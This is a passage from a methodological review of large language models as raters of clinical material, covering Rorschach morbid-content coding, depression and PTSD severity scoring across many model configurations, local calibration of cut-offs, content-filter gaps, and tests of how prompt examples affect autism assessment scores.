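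Meyer and colleagues also measured how closely trained people agree on the same code, which is more informative. They used pairs of students and pairs of experienced coders, who each scored more than 60 patients' records.

| Raters compared, morbid content | Kappa per response | ICC per patient |
|---|---|---|
| LLM and human codes | 0.72–0.74 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Two students | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Two experienced coders | 0.90 | 0.95 |
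| Original codes and 10% random error | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Original codes and 30% random error | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The model did worse than the students on individual responses. It would miss 28 of the 109 morbid responses above, while a student would miss about 20 of those marked by another student, and an experienced coder about 10 of those marked by another experienced coder.

Part of the gap comes from how often the patients gave morbid responses. In Meyer and colleagues' four clinical samples combined, 8.4 percent of responses were morbid, and kappa tends to be higher when a code is less rare. If the model had the same rates of misses and false alarms in samples like those, its kappa would be about 0.77, which is closer to the students' figure but still below it.

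A human benchmark also depends on the coders' skill. Meyer and colleagues note that the less proficient coder largely determines the agreement between a pair, so an expert paired with a beginner would get a low figure. The same applies when one of the pair is a model. The kappa of 0.73 does not show whether the model or the human was wrong about each of the 56 disputed responses, and some may be human errors. Someone has to read those responses to find out, as two experts did with the largest disagreements in the study of psychosis risk.

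Average reliability across a whole test is a poor benchmark for a single code. Viglione, Blume Marcovici and colleagues (2012), in *An Inter-Rater Reliability Study for the Rorschach Performance Assessment System*, found a mean ICC of 0.88 across the codes of a newer Rorschach system. *Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS) Interrater Reliability in a Brazilian Adolescent Sample* found a mean of 0.89, but across four studies the figure was 0.87 for common codes and 0.78 for rare ones. A model that reached 0.85 would look better than human raters if its developers chose the figure for rare codes, and worse if they chose any of the others.

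### How summing raises agreement

When the codes are added up for each patient, the model's agreement with the human coders matches that of experienced coders and exceeds that of students. This is mainly because misses and false alarms cancel out in the total, as they did in the invented picnic memory.

Meyer and colleagues found this effect across the whole test. Averaged over 108 codes, the students' agreement rose from 0.69 per response to 0.78 per patient, while experienced coders' agreement rose only from 0.91 to 0.93. Adding up each patient's codes helps careless coders most because they make more errors that can cancel out.

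Cancellation alone does not explain a rise from 0.73 to 0.94, however. On the counts above, the model and the humans disagree on 56 responses, or 0.67 per patient. If each disagreement is as likely to raise the model's total as to lower it, the variance of the difference between the two totals is also about 0.67, and

ICC ≈ 1 − 0.67 / (2 × variance of the patients' totals)

The average patient gives 1.3 morbid responses. If patients differed only by chance in how many they gave, their totals would have a variance of about 1.3 and the ICC would be 0.74, close to the kappa. An ICC of 0.94 requires a variance of about 6, which means that many patients give no morbid responses and a few give a great many.

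The ICC of 0.94 to 0.95 therefore depends partly on which 84 patients were studied. ICCs vary especially widely between small samples. Meyer and colleagues found an ICC of 0.89 for morbid content in all 219 of their patients, but when they drew 100 random samples of 20 patients from the same records, it fell as low as 0.34 in one of them. A sample of 84 is respectable by comparison.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. In Meyer and colleagues' student sample, one patient gave eight sexual responses. One coder also coded all eight as anatomy, while the other also coded them all as part of a human figure. The disagreement over this one patient lowered the ICC for anatomy from 0.86 to 0.61. An LLM rater could make similarly consistent errors with morbid content. If the rubric does not count X-rays as damage but the model does, a patient who sees eight X-rays will wrongly get eight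 morbid codes.

The three runs of Pimentel and Meyer's model agreed with one another at 0.97 to 0.99, so it made nearly the same errors every time. Adding up different responses from the same patient removed most of the effect of these errors, which suggests that the model seldom misread a patient's responses all in one direction. Its totals are therefore much more trustworthy than its individual codes. A psychologist who used the software to find morbid responses to discuss with the patient would be relying on the individual codes.

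### Correlations with a personality test

Even an ICC of 0.94 leaves open how the model's totals relate to anything else. If the human totals (H) correlate with the model's (M) and with a criterion (C), the model's correlation with the criterion must lie within these limits:

r(MC) = r(HM) × r(HC) ± √[(1 − r(HM)²) × (1 − r(HC)²)]

With a correlation of 0.945 between the model and human totals and 0.60 between the human totals and the criterion, the model's correlation with the criterion could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.83. Researchers have to measure that correlation directly, because the small part of the model's score that differs from the human score might be noise or might contain useful information.

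Pimentel and Meyer did so with scales from a personality test. The model's totals correlated with these scales at 0.59 to 0.71, and the human totals at 0.54 to 0.65. The model's totals therefore tracked the scales at least as well as the human totals did. They may have tracked them slightly better, though a difference of 0.05 or 0.06 between two such closely related totals is on the border of statistical significance with 84 patients.

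A higher correlation does not necessarily mean better coding. The model may apply the rule more consistently than tired people do. It may also respond to gloomy language that the rule does not cover, which would make its score more a measure of distress and less a measure of morbid content as defined. Researchers could test this by checking whether the responses that only the model marked are related to the personality scales. Talkativeness could also raise the correlation, and a partial correlation controlling for the number of responses would show by how much.

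The sample is the main reason for caution. Pimentel and Meyer selected it because the human codes were already known to correlate with the criterion. Such samples are unusual, as Meyer's earlier research shows. *On the integration of personality assessment methods* (Meyer, 1997) compared the Rorschach with the MMPI-2, a long self-report questionnaire. Overall, scales of unhappiness from the two tests were uncorrelated. The average correlation was 0.59 among patients who had approached both tests in the same way, whether openly or guardedly, and −0.54 among those who had been open on one and guarded on the other.

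Critics objected that this method leaves out most of the patients. Meyer, Riethmiller and colleagues (2000), in *A Replication of Rorschach and MMPI–2 Convergent Validity*, acknowledge that selecting patients this way is unusual and calls for caution. They repeated the analysis with 327 outpatients in Tennessee and found the same pattern. They also ran three tests for statistical artefacts and found none that accounted for the pattern.

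Selection was reasonable for Pimentel and Meyer's purpose. They wanted to know whether a model's codes preserve a relation that human codes have, and they could test this only where the relation exists. In an unselected group, the correlation between the human codes and the questionnaire might be about zero, and a model that assigned codes at random would match it. If anything, the selection favoured the human coders, because some of the correlation that led to the sample's selection may have come from chance variation in the human codes, which the model's codes would only partly share.

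But the correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 do not apply to unselected patients. Based on Meyer's earlier figures, the expected correlation among those patients is close to zero, however well the model codes. The selection may also have raised the ICC. Meyer and colleagues measured a patient's approach to the Rorschach with an index that includes the number of morbid responses, and they kept patients from the two ends of the range. If the 84 patients were matched in this way, they would differ more in morbid content than ordinary patients do, and that wider spread would make agreement on totals look better.

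A harder check would use the patients who were open on one test and guarded on the other. A model that codes as people do should reproduce a negative correlation in this group.

### One code among more than a hundred

Morbid content is one of the easier codes for a language model because the evidence is usually in the words themselves ("dead", "torn", "bleeding") and the definition fits in a short prompt. It is also fairly easy for people. Meyer and colleagues' students reached a kappa of 0.81 on it, compared with 0.59 on the code for unusual but reasonable readings of the blot's shape and 0.35 on the code for incongruous combinations, in which a single object has features that don't belong together.

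Some codes also require evidence that a transcript lacks. A coder has to know which part of the blot the person was looking at, and whether that part resembles what the person described. A text-only model cannot judge this unless someone supplies the location and a list of usual answers.

The results for morbid content therefore do not show how well a model would code the rest of the test. The same two-stage procedure can be used for other codes, but each code needs its own balanced set, prompt and human benchmark. The rarest codes also need very large samples. A code that applies to one response in 200 would appear about 11 times in 2,176 responses, so a few disagreements could lower its kappa from excellent to poor.

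### Responses that the filter blocked

Companies that offer LLMs as a service often run a separate content filter that checks requests and answers for violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing material. If the filter blocks a request, the researcher receives an error or a refusal instead of a score. A content filter blocked some of the responses in Pimentel and Meyer's study.

A description of a mangled body is more likely to trigger a content filter than a description of a butterfly, and mangled bodies are what the morbid code is meant to count. The missing ratings are therefore not scattered at random. If they were, they would do little harm, because the remaining responses would still represent the patient fairly.

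Suppose a patient gives 25 responses, six of them morbid, and the filter blocks the two most graphic. If the software treats a missing score as zero, the patient's total is four. Scaling the total up to allow for the missing responses hardly helps, because 4 out of 23 corresponds to 4.3 out of 25. Another patient who gives four mildly gloomy responses, none of them blocked, gets the same total, but only because the filter removed the first patient's most disturbing responses.

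This kind of error grows with the severity of what the test measures, because the most troubled patients may lose several responses each while patients with nothing alarming to report lose none. Repeated runs do not help if the filter blocks the same response every time. Agreement statistics may not reveal the problem either. If researchers drop the blocked responses from both the model's and the human's totals before comparing them, the totals can match perfectly although both are too low. Dropping these responses could even lower the kappa for single responses, since the most graphic ones are probably the easiest to code.

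Coding every blocked response as morbid would be unreliable, because filters can also block sexual content. The patient with eight sexual responses might then receive a high morbid score without having described any damage.

A clinic can pass blocked responses to a human coder, who would see only a few per patient. If no coder is available, the clinic can report a range. For the patient in the example, it would report "four to six morbid responses, two responses blocked", and the psychologist would know to read those two. Researchers can report how many responses the filter blocked and how many of those the human coders had marked as morbid, which shows whether the blocked responses were mostly morbid.

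The same difficulty would arise with interviews about suicide, abuse or violent delusions, and a whole transcript might go unscored. An open-weight model run on the clinic's own computer has no provider's filter, but it may still refuse to answer because of its training. It would also be a different rater, so both stages of the validation would have to be repeated.

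## Depression interviews scored by 880 configurations

A clinic that screens for depression usually gives patients a questionnaire and offers further assessment to everyone who scores above a cut-off. An LLM could make the same decision by rating a recorded conversation, and several recent studies show that such ratings contain information about how ill people are. But when Lin ran 880 configurations on the same interviews, the decision about a given patient depended heavily on the configuration.

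### Trauma narratives and daily diaries

The largest of the favourable studies concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rather than depression. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on recordings of 1,437 people who had responded to the attacks on the World Trade Center. Each person spent an average of seven and a half minutes answering on-screen questions about their life and the attacks. They also filled in the PTSD Checklist, which has 17 symptoms scored from 1 to 5, and the models estimated their total scores.

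For 187 of the transcripts, two graduate students in clinical psychology estimated the totals too.

| Rater | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 |
| Smaller model trained on such transcripts | 0.45 |
| Graduate students | 0.44 |

GPT-5's lead over the students is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), though Llama's lead was borderline (p = 0.049). The students had practised on 70 other transcripts and seen the true score after each one. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (ICC = 0.96), but their scores still differed somewhat from what the speakers reported on a questionnaire.

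GPT-5's estimates also contained a little information that the questionnaire did not. Among people with the same current questionnaire score, those with higher estimates tended to report more symptoms about a year later (partial correlation 0.13).

*Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* reports a smaller study with a better criterion, a clinical interview. For two or three weeks, 108 adults spent about a minute a day describing the most significant event of their day. The interview took place before the diaries began, so the interviewer and the models relied on different words. LLM ratings of depression, averaged over the days, correlated at 0.53 with the severity of major depression in the interview (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.68). In a regression that also included participants' own depression ratings, the LLM ratings still had a standardised coefficient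 of 0.33 (interval 0.07 to 0.58).

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) used the same diaries to rate five broader kinds of problem, averaging the scores of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' ratings of negative affectivity, the tendency to feel distress, correlated at 0.54 with interviewers' ratings of the same trait. Their ratings of disinhibition, the tendency to act on impulse, correlated at only 0.32 with interviewers' ratings of disinhibition but at 0.50 with interviewers' ratings of negative affectivity. Both sets of model ratings probably reflected general distress.

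These studies evaluate the ratings by correlations and average errors across a group. A clinic will usually use one model, one prompt and one cut-off, and correlations don't show how many of its patients would get a different decision under another reasonable set-up.

### One set of interviews, 880 configurations

Lin used 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a research collection in which adults talk with an animated interviewer that a person controls from another room. Before the interview, each participant completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that asks how often eight symptoms of depression have occurred in the past two weeks. Each symptom is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and a total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as a positive screen. Fifty-seven participants (30 percent) screened positive.

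Eleven open-weight models scored every interview, once from the participant's words alone and once from the whole conversation. There were five wordings of the request. Besides the three described earlier, one told the model to answer as the participant would, and another told it to use every cue, including what the participant avoided talking about. The model either rated the eight symptoms separately or gave a total directly. For separate symptoms it answered with digits, with the letters A to D, or with the same letters in reverse order. The software then used either the most likely answer or the probability-weighted average. This gives

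11 models × 2 views × (5 wordings × 3 formats × 2 scoring rules + 5 wordings × 2 scoring rules) = 880 configurations

Lin registered the hypotheses and finalized the analysis code before comparing any scores with the questionnaires, and later applied the same procedure once to 86 new interviews from a related collection, E-DAIC. E-DAIC supplies only the participant's side of the conversation (*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, 2026), so the second test had 440 configurations.

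No participant got the same decision from all 880 configurations. For 91 percent of participants, the share of configurations that flagged them was between 20 and 80 percent. Exactly half of the configurations placed one person with a PHQ-8 score of 5, which indicates mild symptoms, above the cut-off.

Some configurations performed badly. Their AUCs for separating people with positive screens from the rest ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. But 540 configurations reached 0.70, which published studies often treat as acceptable, and two of these picked at random still disagreed on 40 percent of participants, compared with 50 percent for two coin tosses. The figure was the same in the new interviews.

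### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability analysis splits the variation in a set of scores into parts due to the people and parts due to the method of rating them. Educational researchers use it to separate differences between students from differences between tasks and graders, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does for essays with human and AI graders. With only people and models to consider, each score is a sum of four parts:

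score = overall average + person effect + model effect + person-by-model interaction

Here are invented scores for three people from two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Carla | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **Average** | **7** | **11** | **9** |

Carla's person effect is +2 because her average is 2 points above the overall average of 9. Model 1's effect is −2. Together, these effects predict that Model 1 would give Carla a score of 9 + 2 − 2 = 9, but it gave her 11. The extra 2 points are the interaction. An interaction can change who ranks first, which a model effect can't do because it shifts everyone's score by the same amount. Here, Model 1 ranks Carla highest and Model 2 ranks Ben highest.

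Lin's analysis covered the 330 configurations that added up probability-weighted symptom scores. It included five factors (person, model, wording, answer format and view of the conversation) and all their interactions.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format together | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5% |
| Person and model together | 8.1% |
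| Wording | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| All other interactions and view | 22.0% |

On the 24-point scale, the standard deviation was about 2.6 points between models and 1.6 between people. A score therefore usually depended more on which model produced it than on whose interview it was.

The analysis also gives a coefficient called dependability, which treats everything except stable differences between people as error:

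dependability = person variance / (person variance + all other variance)

For a single configuration, this is about 0.11. A researcher who only wants to rank people can ignore whatever raises or lowers everyone's score equally. That leaves the variance that involves the person in any way, which is 31 percent of the total, so the corresponding figure for ranking is 10.5/31, or 0.34.

Averaging over several configurations reduces the error, because the error from each source is divided by the number of models, wordings or formats in the average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variance, so that researchers can spend their budget on, say, more wordings rather than more repeats. In Lin's data, averaging all 11 models, five wordings and three formats raised dependability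 only to 0.53, because 11 models and three formats are still small samples when they differ this much.

The 30 percent figure depends on which models a researcher includes, and Lin deliberately included a wide range. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, flagged 99 percent of participants in its median configuration, which makes it unsuitable for clinical use. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the variance between models ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 times the variance between people, compared with 2.8 times in the full set. In the new interviews, models accounted for 26.2 percent of the variance and people for 13.0 percent. The size of the ratio is uncertain, but models varied more than people in every version of the analysis.

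### Equal rankings, different numbers flagged

Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in their typical configurations. For every 100 people like those in the study, they would have made these decisions:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens found, out of 30 | 16 | 29 |
| Others flagged, out of 70 | 8 | 51 |

A clinic using the first would miss nearly half the people it was looking for. With the second, it would miss one person but have to assess most of its patients.

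The AUC cannot reveal this difference because, like the Pearson correlation, it ignores offsets. Lin found that a configuration's offset, here its average over-rating of the PHQ-8, accounted for 91 percent of the variation in how many people it flagged. The fitted curve was

share flagged = Φ((b − c) / s)

where b is the offset, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c is the offset at which half the participants are flagged, and s sets how steep the curve is. Near the middle, each extra point of over-rating flagged 13 more people per 100, which makes s about 3.1. A configuration that rated people 3 points higher than one that flagged half of them would therefore flag about 84 percent.

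Lin acknowledges that some of this relation is inevitable, because the offset and the share flagged come from the same scores. The 24 and 80 are also an extreme example, because Lin chose the pair of models with nearly equal AUCs that differed most in the share flagged. Across all pairs of acceptable configurations with AUCs within 0.02 of each other, the median difference in the share of patients flagged was still 28 percentage points.

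Offsets also occur in large models. In the trauma study, scores from the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both correlated with self-report at 0.426, but their average errors were 10.95 and 13.80 points. *ADAPTS* (2026), which concerns ratings of clinician interviews, also warns that a model can preserve patients' relative severity while scoring them consistently too high or too low.

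### Answer letters and inference software

Some of the choices that changed decisions have no clinical meaning. In one format, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". In another, Lin reversed the letters but kept the interview and the symptom descriptions the same. This changed the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points across the models, and by 85 points in the worst case. This is probably because some models tend to choose a particular letter whatever it stands for. A slight tendency to choose A lowers the score in the first format and raises it in the second.

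Digits avoided most of this problem. The median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

The next table shows how many participants got a different decision when a single choice changed and everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Median share of decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A different model | 35% |
| One overall rating instead of a sum of symptoms | 24% |
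| Counting unmentioned symptoms as absent | 21% |
| Different inference software and a compressed model file | 21% |
| Reversed answer letters | 20% |
| The whole conversation instead of the participant's words | 11% |
| "You are an experienced psychiatrist" | 7% |
| Automatic instead of manual transcripts | 5% |

Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B with two different inference programs, which load a model's weights and run the calculations. One used 16 bits per weight, and the other used a file compressed to about 4 bits per weight, as people often do to fit a model on an ordinary computer. The two set-ups produced different decisions for 21 percent of participants in the median configuration and 35 percent in the worst. Lin changed the program and the compression together, so the comparison doesn't show which was responsible. A paper should therefore report both, because the model name "Qwen2.5 7B" and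 the full prompt aren't enough to identify the set-up.

Counting unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share flagged by a median of 27 percentage points. Unlike the other changes, this one is a real clinical policy. A clinic might reasonably adopt it or not, but it has to make that choice deliberately.

### Internal consistency, trauma symptoms and talkativeness

A developer without questionnaire scores might be able to use alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, to choose among configurations of the same model, where its median correlation with AUC was 0.51 (0.34 in the new interviews). Alpha was a poor guide across all the configurations that summed symptoms, where its rank correlation with AUC was 0.02 (−0.06 in the new interviews).

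These results are compatible. One model may show a strong halo effect, and therefore a high alpha, in every configuration, while another may rate the symptoms more separately. Comparing the two models' alphas mostly measures this difference. The halo effect stays roughly constant across prompts for the same model, so alpha might help a little in choosing a prompt, but it is useless for choosing a model.

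Agreement between scores under different wordings predicted AUC better, with a correlation of 0.71 across all configurations and 0.67 within models. Lin then tested whether a developer could use this agreement to find the best configuration. In the new interviews, the configuration whose scores agreed most across rewordings beat a plain default in only 5 of the 11 models. A developer can therefore treat poor agreement as a warning sign but can't rely on good agreement to find a configuration better than the default.

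The scores also correlated with participants' answers to a checklist of PTSD symptoms. Only 4 percent of configurations produced scores that correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with this checklist. The two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.84, so Lin draws no conclusion about whether the models can distinguish depression from PTSD.

Among participants below the cut-off, those with more trauma symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. The partial correlation was 0.36, and 0.23 in the new interviews, where it was barely significant. Talkative participants were also flagged more often than their scores predicted, with partial correlations of 0.25 and 0.26.

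Someone who talks for longer has more opportunities to mention a bad night or an argument, and a model looking for symptoms may count each one. But the PHQ-8 is also imprecise, so two people with the same score can differ in how depressed they are, and the one who has more trauma symptoms or says more may be the more depressed. These correlations cannot distinguish bias in the model's ratings from error in the questionnaire.

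Kaliosis and colleagues found better evidence of specificity. Among the 705 people who had also rated their general negative mood, the LLM's estimates correlated more strongly with PTSD symptoms (0.634) than with negative mood (0.384). However, GPT-5's estimates were only somewhat better at identifying people diagnosed with PTSD (AUC 0.753) than those diagnosed with depression (AUC 0.694).

### What 40 labelled patients can repair

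If offsets cause most of the disagreement, a clinic can correct for them by asking some of its own patients to fill in the questionnaire. Lin simulated this 200 times, each time treating the PHQ-8 scores of 40 randomly chosen participants as known. Lin kept the configurations whose AUC was at least 0.70 in those 40, gave each a new cut-off according to one of five rules, and tested the decisions on everyone else.

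| Rule for the cut-off | Disagreement between two configurations | Correct decisions | Positive screens found (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off of 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% |
| Subtract the average over-rating | 18% | 75% | 39% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | 17% | 75% | 45% |
| Match the share of positive screens | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Find at least 80% of positive screens | 27% | 68% | 78% |

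Under the fourth rule, if 12 of the 40 patients screen positive on the questionnaire, the clinic sets the cut-off so that the model also flags 12. This reduced the disagreement from 40 to 20 percent, and from 40 to 21 percent in the new interviews.

The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because only 30 percent of participants screened positive, so a clinic that flagged nobody would have been right about 70 percent of them. Low disagreement can also be misleading, because two configurations that flag hardly anyone will agree about most people. The three rules with the least disagreement flagged fewer than half of the participants who screened positive. A clinic more concerned about missed cases than unnecessary appointments would probably choose the last rule and accept more disagreement.

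About one person in five still got a different decision, and more labels did not help. With 80 labelled participants instead of 40, the disagreement was still 20 percent. The reason is that all these rules move a model's cut-off without changing the order of its scores. For any increasing function f,

if score(Ben) > score(Carla), then f(score(Ben)) > f(score(Carla))

In the invented example, Model 2 scores people 4 points higher than Model 1 on average. Subtracting 4 from Model 2's scores gives Anna 6, Ben 8 and Carla 7, and makes the two averages equal. But if the clinic has one appointment to offer to the person with the highest score, it would still choose Carla using Model 1 and Ben using Model 2.

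Lin separates the two kinds of disagreement with a simple identity. If two configurations flag shares p(A) and p(B) of the participants,

disagreement = |p(A) − p(B)| + 2 × min(share flagged only by A, share flagged only by B)

The first term is the disagreement that must occur when one configuration flags more people than another. At the original cut-off, it accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. The lenient configurations mostly flagged everyone the strict ones did, plus others.

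Lin then made each configuration flag as many people as had screened positive. Acceptable configurations now disagreed on 18 percent of participants. With 30 appointments for 100 patients, two configurations would choose about 21 of the same people and differ on the other nine. At the original cut-off, almost half the disagreement concerned people who reported few or no symptoms. When the configurations all flagged the same number, they rarely disagreed about those people and disagreed most about people with moderate or severe symptoms.

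Reducing the remaining disagreement requires a method that changes the rankings, such as pooling several models. A majority vote of the recalibrated configurations was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a single configuration. Lin also tried classifying only the 71 percent of participants on whom at least 80 percent of configurations agreed, and the majority vote was correct for 86 percent of them. This excluded nearly half the people with positive screens and only about a fifth of the others, so the clinic would need another way to assess many of the people it most wanted to find.

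### Larger models, written reasoning and clinicians

The interviews' licence required Lin to process them locally, and the largest model had 21 billion parameters. The models did not reason in writing before answering; the software read the probability of each answer after a fixed cue such as "Answer:". Among these models, the larger ones ranked people better and their decisions were more alike, but even the largest flagged very different numbers of people in different configurations.

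*LLAMADRS*, by Kebe, Girard and colleagues, tested 25 open-weight models with up to 400 billion parameters on 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients. Many of the models reasoned in writing. Trained research assistants had conducted the interviews and scored ten symptoms on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), which has a maximum total of 60. When the software added up the separate symptom scores, every model with at least 14 billion parameters had an average error between 3.6 and 4.8 points.

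These models also reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.88 for identifying totals of 20 or more, which about half the interviews had. In this sample, a model with an F1 of 0.85 was wrong about at most 17.5 percent of interviews. Two such models could therefore disagree about at most 35 percent, and probably far fewer, since they would often make the same mistakes. That is less disagreement than the 40 percent among Lin's acceptable configurations.

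The model gpt-oss 20B appears in both studies. In Lin's, it found only 31 percent of positive screens in the median configuration, but in *LLAMADRS* it reached an F1 of 0.85 with written reasoning and a detailed prompt. The difference can't be credited to reasoning alone, because the MADRS interviewers asked about the symptoms the model had to rate, which left it less to infer. In a separate test of one model, Kebe and colleagues found that reasoning reduced the average error per symptom from 1.15 to 0.97 when the prompt had neither definitions nor worked examples, but made almost no difference when it had both (0.88 without reasoning and 0.89 with it). *Dep-LLM* (2026) reports that a more structured procedure outperformed a plain request on the DAIC-WOZ interviews with all 21 models it covers.

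Even larger models were sensitive to how researchers asked for the score. The average error of gpt-oss 120B rose from 3.78 to 6.80 points when it gave a total directly instead of rating each symptom. For PTSD, however, Kaliosis and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's estimates correlated better with self-report when it gave a total directly (0.443) than when the researchers added up four subscales (0.407). A clinic can't assume that the better method for one questionnaire will be better for another.

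The trauma study has the most encouraging result for commercial models. Kaliosis and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to match the average and spread of the true scores. This cut Llama 3.1 70B's average error from 10.95 to 8.25 points but raised GPT-5's slightly, from 7.89 to 8.49, which suggests that GPT-5 had little offset to remove. GPT-5's error fell with more reasoning, from 8.18 points at the lowest setting to 7.72 at the highest.

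The choice between commercial models still matters. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) reports accuracies for diagnosing depression of 77 percent for GPT-4o mini, 85 percent for GPT-5 mini and 86 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Two models that are each right 85 percent of the time might make the same errors or entirely different ones, so these accuracies don't show how often the models would disagree about a patient. Measuring that would require repeating Lin's experiment with current frontier models, several wordings and a cut-off.

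The PHQ-8 is another limitation because it is a self-report, not a diagnosis. Some apparent errors may be correct detections of depression that the participant had played down. This affects the accuracy figures but not the disagreement between configurations, because if two of them classify the same person differently, one must be wrong.

No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so the study can't show whether people would have disagreed less than the configurations did. Human raters vary too, as the clinicians in Mannheim did. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same recorded interviews. Psychiatrists responded to such findings by writing explicit criteria and structured interviews. The two graduate students in the trauma study trained together and discussed their ratings after every 50 transcripts, so their results show how closely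 people can agree under those conditions. A fair comparison with the 880 configurations would need clinicians with different training and habits.

### Lin's five checks

Lin recommends five checks before a clinic uses such ratings in patient care. The first is to run several defensible configurations and report how often their decisions differ, and whether they differ in how many people they flag or in which people. Careful choices will not eliminate these differences, since Lin found that 44 configurations that used digits, summed the symptoms and had one of the two most conventional wordings still disagreed about 31 percent of participants.

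Second, the clinic should choose a neutral configuration in advance, such as the questionnaire's own wording with numeric answers, and then reword the request to see whether the scores change.

The third check is to set the cut-off with a few dozen local patients and measure how much disagreement about individuals remains. A correction calculated on patients from elsewhere may not work. When Lin subtracted each configuration's offset in the first set of interviews from its scores in the second, the median share flagged fell from 51 to 23 percent, well below the 34 percent who had screened positive. Cut-offs chosen to match the share of positive screens in the first set did better, flagging 37 percent.

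Fourth, the clinic should find out what else affects the score, including related conditions and the clinician's own words. In Lin's study, scores based only on the interviewer's side of the conversation had a median AUC of 0.59, slightly better than chance, probably because the hidden operator chose follow-up questions based on the participant's answers. A doctor who already suspects depression will ask about sleep and appetite, so if a model reads the whole conversation, its score may partly reflect the doctor's suspicion.

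The last step is to keep the model, its numerical precision, the inference software, the transcription and the prompt wording fixed. This matters most when a clinic follows one patient over time. If her score falls by four points after a month of treatment, and the clinic updated its software during that month, nobody can tell how much of the drop reflects a change in her condition. The clinic therefore needs to know when any of these components changes, and should validate the ratings again each time.

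## What a rater responds to: false examples, faulty transcripts and cited evidence

A clinic can keep its whole configuration fixed and still not know which parts of a transcript affect the scores. This can't be learned from the model's weights, but anyone who can run the model can test it by changing one part of the input, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the score changes. Lin did this by reversing the answer letters and by supplying only the interviewer's words.

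Such tests need a control. Suppose a clinic deletes a patient's remark about insomnia and her score drops from 4 to 3. If the score drops just as often when the clinic reruns the unedited transcript, or deletes some other remark of the same length, the drop is little evidence that the rater was responding to the remark about insomnia.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show how a missing comparison can mislead. They copied four words from a model's answer into one of its source passages and checked whether the model then cited that passage. In one version of the test, the model had cited every passage before the edit and cited the edited passages 79 to 90 percent of the time. Without the earlier rate, the later one would look like a strong effect, but the added words had not attracted the citations.

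Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the words an explanation picks out affect a model's answer. Their results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on whether they deleted the words or replaced them with other text.

### False scores in an autism assessment

In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), an examiner leads a child through a series of activities and then scores the child's behaviour. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?*, had the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B score eight items that depend mainly on speech, such as conversation, rapport and stereotyped language. Clinicians had scored each item 0, 1 or 2, with higher scores for greater difficulty. The 48 sessions were in Chinese and lasted 28 to 84 minutes, and the automatic transcripts did not mark who was speaking.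 The researchers used eight children's sessions to check the format of the model's answers and the other 40 for the test.

Developers often put expert-scored examples in the prompt so that the model will adopt the experts' scale. For each item, the model here received summaries of the evidence from three other children, with the clinicians' scores of 0, 1 and 2. The placebo version kept the summaries but made every score wrong: 0 became 1, 1 became 2, and 2 became 0. If the model learns the clinicians' scale from the examples, false scores should lower its agreement with the clinicians.

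The table gives the average weighted kappa over the eight items.

| Method | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| Extracted evidence, no examples | 0.22 |
| Extracted evidence, examples with correct scores | 0.25 |
| Extracted evidence, examples with false scores | 0.23 |
| Full transcript, no examples | 0.30 |
| Full transcript with batch calibration (exploratory) | 0.46 |

The correct scores brought no detectable benefit, but with 40 children, the study cannot rule out a small one. The lower confidence bound for the difference was −0.08, so if the uncertainty is symmetric, correct scores might have helped by as much as 0.10.

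Falsifying the scores changed 107 of 318 predictions (34 percent), so the model had not simply ignored them. Of the changed predictions, 61 percent moved in the direction of the false scores, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The changes had little net effect on accuracy, because 45 wrong predictions became right, 38 right ones became wrong, and the other 24 went from one wrong score to another.

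Some of the 34 percent may be ordinary variation between runs, which Lin and colleagues did not measure. They repeated the test without written reasoning, which removes most of that variation. This time 14 percent of predictions changed, and two-thirds of those changes followed the false scores. Agreement was again the same with correct and false scores. For a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, agreement was 0.26 with either set.

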